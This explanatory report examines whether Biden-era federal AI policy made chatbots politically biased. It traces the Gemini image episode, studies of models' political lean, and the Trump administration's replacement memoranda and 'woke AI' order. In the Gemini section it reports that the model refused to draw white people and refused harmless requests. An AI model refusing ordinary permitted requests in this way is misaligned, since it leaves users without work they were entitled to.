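The House Judiciary Committee has published little or nothing from the request. Its list of letters runs to July 2026 and shows no follow-up subpoena. Its *Reports* list has no entry on Biden and AI companies after the staff report of December 2024. Both lists have gaps, and companies may have handed over records that the Committee has kept private. But Jordan had a strong political motive to publish any email in which a Biden official told a company to change a model's answers.

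Jordan's later demands on AI companies concerned foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025 about its dealings with regulators in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil. By March 2026 technology companies had produced thousands of documents on that subject, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The Committee can get records when it uses subpoenas, so it may have produced none about Biden partly because it did not try as hard to get them.

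The suspicion has some basis, because the administration did pressure social media companies. Reason (2025) reported that in September 2025 a lawyer for Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, told Jordan that senior Biden officials had "pressed" the company about users' COVID-19 posts that did not break its rules. The lawyer added that Alphabet had continued to set and enforce its policies independently. Raskin (2025), the Committee's senior Democrat, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had testified to no coercion or undue pressure, and suggested that the company was appeasing Trump. Within days of the lawyer's statement, YouTube settled a lawsuit Trump had brought against it for $24.5 million.

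Both accounts have weaknesses. The company's letter was unsworn and served the company's interests, while in several of the answers Raskin quoted, witnesses said only that they could not recall any coercion. Repeated requests can also influence a company without being coercive. But the episode concerned posts on YouTube, so it makes similar pressure on AI developers more believable without showing that it happened.

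### Google's Gemini pictures

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Users soon found that it depicted some German soldiers from 1943 and some of America's founders as people of color, and sometimes refused to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Many critics took this behavior as proof that DEI had taken over AI.

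Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive in charge of search, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong*, without mentioning the government. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want variety. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far too cautious and refused harmless requests.

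The failure came almost four months after Biden signed EO 14110 and about five weeks before OMB issued M-24-10. The final memorandum therefore can't have caused it, although a draft had been public since November. NIST's comment on pictures of CEOs and judges came after the memorandum. EO 14110 and the voluntary commitments were early enough to have influenced it, but neither called for diverse pictures.

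The technique also predated the policy. In July 2022, before the Blueprint came out, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL·E 2 would show more diverse people when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. In 2018, when Trump was president, Google had promised in its AI principles to avoid "unfair bias." The companies also had commercial reasons to use the technique. Earlier image generators had drawn bad publicity for showing nearly all professionals as white men, and Google has customers worldwide.

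Google might have preferred not to blame a sitting administration in 2024. By September 2025 it had a strong incentive to blame Biden's officials, and its parent company, Alphabet, did blame them over YouTube. Neither company has publicly blamed them for Gemini. The episode is good evidence that a company's diversity efforts can make a product inaccurate, as Sacks and Andreessen complained, but poor evidence of a federal mandate.

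### Political lean before and after the policy

The problems with Gemini involved one product in one month, but researchers have also measured chatbots' political leanings more systematically, starting soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT 630 statements from a political compass test and two tools that match voters to parties. Its answers were left-libertarian and closest to the positions of the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. It favored taxing flights and limiting rent increases, which have little to do with discrimination. ChatGPT appeared eight weeks after the non-binding Blueprint and eleven months before EO 14110, so a federal order can hardly explain the lean.

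*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) points to companies' tuning as a likelier source of models' political leanings. The study compared nine models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Answers from models trained only to predict text were closer to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. After companies tuned models with human ratings, the answers shifted toward those of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of OpenAI's tuned models gave answers approving of Biden more than 99% of the time, far above the public's approval rate. This supports the view that companies' choices matter, though the raters' preferences could have produced the shift without anyone intending it.

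Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, ten times each, and most of the results were left of center. The untuned models he tested landed near the center, but their answers were often incoherent, so they are a weak basis for comparison. The multiple-choice format is also a problem because few people use chatbots that way. Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models give different answers when they can write freely than when they must pick an option.

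Democrats dispute that the lean is bias. Senator Ed Markey told AI companies in July 2025 that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) gives him some support. It found that models trained to prefer true statements to false ones also came to prefer left-leaning political statements. But many political questions have no factual answer, and accuracy can't explain a consistent lean on those. Markey also cited a statement by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. This is weak evidence, because chatbots are not reliable sources on their own training.

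The lean persisted in 2025, after Trump had revoked EO 14110. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left lean. Respondents also placed xAI's models on the left, though Musk had promised an alternative to "woke" AI. But many of the models dated from before the revocation, so the survey is only a partial test of the revocation's effect.

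Companies' tests of newer models suggest a smaller problem. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scored GPT-5 as roughly 30% less biased than its predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts still produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published that November, Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and had another model judge whether they handled both equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Both companies were testing their own products, and Anthropic's test measures equal treatment of users, so a model could score well and still lean left when asked for its own view.

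The timing of a political lean in AI models doesn't show whether Biden's policy caused it. A lean that existed before EO 14110 had some other origin, but the order could still have strengthened it. If the lean continued after the order was revoked, it didn't depend on the order staying in force, but the order may have contributed to it, because companies reuse data, tuning methods and staff. If models became more balanced in 2025, the cause could be the end of Biden's policy, opposing pressure from Trump, or customer complaints. No one has otherwise identical models built without the Biden documents to compare against.

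Models from abroad are the nearest thing to a comparison. The 24 chatbots Rozado tested included some built on models from Mistral, a French company, and Alibaba, a Chinese one, and these also leaned left. Neither company had signed the White House commitments. Their models may have picked up some of the lean from text written by American chatbots, but they also trained on much of the same internet text as American models, which is probably the simpler explanation.

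## What was revoked in 2025 and what was kept

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal EO 14110, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Ten weeks later, his officials replaced the rules that actually bound agencies, but they kept most of the provisions.

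### January to April 2025

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The list includes EO 14091, on racial equity, and EO 14110, on AI, which appears between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump wrote that DEI had corrupted American institutions by replacing merit with "a divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy". He also complained about immigration and climate policy, but he gave no reason specific to AI.

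Three days later, Trump came closer to the conservative charge that Biden's policy was ideological. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (EO 14179, 2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but did not identify any provision of Biden's order that had produced such bias. It set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to review agencies' actions under EO 14110 against that policy. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 to match.

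M-24-10 stayed in force until 3 April, ten days after the deadline, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21. OMB replaced the companion memorandum on buying AI the same day. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained that revoking Biden's order did not deal with the actions agencies had taken under it. For the first 73 days of Trump's term, his agencies therefore had a formal duty to mitigate disparities that "decrease equity", although he had revoked the order that defined equity.

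The Blueprint had no legal force, so there was nothing to revoke. It came down from the White House website with the rest of Biden's pages, and the National Archives keeps a copy. Its last official role was in M-24-10, where Young encouraged agencies to draw further practices from it. OMB dropped that recommendation in M-25-21 and referred agencies to Trump's orders of 2020 and 2025.

### The two memoranda compared

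Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, signed M-25-21, published as OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its overview criticizes bureaucracy, not ideology. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made the same complaint in the White House's announcement (2025), blaming slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

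| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | A single class, "high-impact" AI, with much the same coverage |
| Testing | Test in real-world conditions and compare performance between demographic groups | Test before deployment; no comparison between groups |
| Impact assessment | Required, with special attention to underserved communities | Required, covering civil rights and any plans to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination |
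| Data on protected traits | Document it and check for proxies | Describe it; no check for proxies |
| Mitigation | Reduce disparities that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that "decrease equity" | Implement "appropriate mitigations" |
| Monitoring | Look for discrimination against protected classes | Where feasible, look for harms, including violations of civil-rights law |
| Individual notice | Tell people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them | Dropped |
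| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | Dropped, except in pilot programs "when possible" |
| Appeals | Provide human review where practicable | Provide human review "when appropriate" |
| Noncompliance | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |

OMB kept the grounds for waivers almost word for word. It also kept AI that limits the reach of protected speech on its list of presumed high-impact uses, but removed the education uses, such as catching students who cheat.

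OMB deleted the word "equitable" from Young's definition of rights-impacting AI, which had covered "equitable access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment", and kept the rest. It also deleted "equity" from a list of risks that still includes safety, fairness and transparency. More importantly, it changed a source of risk that Young had described as outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new wording fits disparate treatment much better than disparate impact.

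An agency that uses AI to flag suspicious benefit claims no longer has to check whether the system is less precise for one group than another. It has to look for violations of civil-rights law, but an unintended disparity in a program the agency runs itself may not violate that law. The administration narrowed the duty further when it began withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement later that April.

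Losing individual notice also weakens human review, a protection that OMB kept. Someone who loses a benefit can still ask for a review, but may not know that software played a part in the decision or what to challenge.

Friedler and Selbst compared the two texts in detail and found the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler helped write the Blueprint, so she has an interest in finding that her work survived, but the texts support the finding. OMB cut the memorandum from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that it may have removed some passages on discrimination because they were repetitive once it merged the two classes of AI. They still conclude that OMB probably meant to narrow the protections, because it removed the words "equity" and "bias" completely and limited the concern to discrimination that was already illegal.

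Even under Biden, agencies did not always carry out the practices that M-24-10 required. Friedler and Selbst looked at the inventories of AI uses that agencies filed after the 2024 election. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 145 uses that affected safety or rights and had extensions for almost all of them. Where it had no extension, its assessments were thorough. For a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide, for example, it checked for bias across demographic groups so that care wouldn't go to the wrong people. The Justice Department listed 140 such uses and took no extensions, but it wrote "None" under key risks for every system in operation that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with a well-known problem of false alerts. OMB did not enforce M-24-10 strictly, whether or not it meant the memo as an ideological mandate.

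### What the continuity shows

M-25-21 gives some support to defenders of the Biden-era policy. The officials who revised M-24-10 were openly hostile to DEI, yet they kept the impact assessments, the testing, the appeals and the stop-use rule. They probably would not have done so if they had thought the whole scheme was ideological. M-25-21 also contains a promise of "strong safeguards for civil rights".

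Congress had ordered OMB to address discriminatory bias, so OMB could not drop the subject. Rewriting the memorandum from scratch would also have been a lot of work, and Friedler and Selbst note that some of the people were the same. Lynne Parker, the OSTP official who helped present the new policy, had worked on AI there under Biden and in Trump's first term. OMB kept the stop-use rule but made it less urgent by giving agencies a new deadline, April 2026, a year away, to put the practices in place.

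The comparison also partly supports the critics. Biden's officials had added an equity goal that went beyond the law. Their successors at OMB removed that language and still had workable instructions, so managing the risks of AI did not depend on it. This supports a narrower charge than the one in the Republican platform, because most of what agencies had to do was not especially left-wing.

However, the cuts are an imperfect measure of how much of M-24-10 was DEI. Individual notice and the opt-out had no particular connection with race or sex. A white farmer denied a federal loan by an algorithm benefited from them as much as anyone else. OMB seems to have cut them to reduce the burden on agencies.

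### The order on "woke AI"

Trump returned to the subject of ideology on 23 July 2025 with EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In it he called DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. His broad definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often models depict different groups, and the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

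His examples were chatbots' mistakes, including Google's pictures of the Founding Fathers. He did not attribute any of them to Biden's policy or mention EO 14110 or M-24-10, though this was an obvious place to argue that federal pressure had made chatbots "woke."

Agencies may now buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two principles:

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
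- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

On 11 December 2025, OMB issued guidance on how agencies should apply the principles, memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. OMB dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the second principle, which makes the rule more even-handed on its face. Every new contract for an LLM must include terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies must ask the vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may ask for more, including the hidden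 instructions that steer the model, its content filters, and the results of tests for political bias.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays to remove the model. OMB told agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract.

In M-24-10, Young only encouraged agencies to ask for the results of tests for discriminatory or misleading outputs, and her binding rules depended on how an agency used a system. Trump and Vought made standards for a model's answers a condition of sale for any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it.

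The condition is less strict than the order's title suggests. Trump told OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments they had built into a model, for example by publishing its instructions. The ban also covers only intentional bias, so a model that leans left because of its training data could pass. Most of the documents that agencies must request are ones Young had already recommended. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and doing too little about existing contracts.

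The policy is still taking effect. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, has drafted a standard AI clause for contracts. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". GSA then issued a policy for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had asked for, as *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) had reported it would. Later that month, the Pentagon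 gave its buyers guidance on truth-seeking and neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). M-26-04 does not bind national security systems, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply it to them.

### The defense and the objections

The administration defends the order on the grounds that a customer may decide what to buy. Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work, but had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. That distinction is reasonable, and it also applies to M-24-10, since Young too dealt with companies only as suppliers. It is less reassuring when a company sells the government much the same model that it sells to the public, because keeping two versions costs money, and so a term in a federal contract can change the answers that ordinary users get.

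Civil-rights groups reject the premise. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference told the Associated Press that "there's no such thing as woke AI", only technology that discriminates and technology that works for everyone. That goes too far, as Google's inaccurate pictures showed. The groups have a stronger case against Trump's definition of DEI. Unconscious bias and systemic racism are subjects of research and dispute, and a model must be able to discuss them to answer questions about them truthfully. A vendor that reads the definition cautiously might train its model to avoid them.

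The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the order from the right for inviting the government to meddle in AI models' output. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee had warned of the same thing when Biden's officials asked companies to reduce "harmful bias". The order's term, "ideological dogmas", is at least as vague, and unlike the earlier request, it is written into contracts. A future Democratic administration could keep the contract terms and change the list of dogmas.

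The Trump administration has since made the same charge against the states. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December executive order, Trump argued that Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law in April 2026. In May, before the law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one centered on notice and human review.
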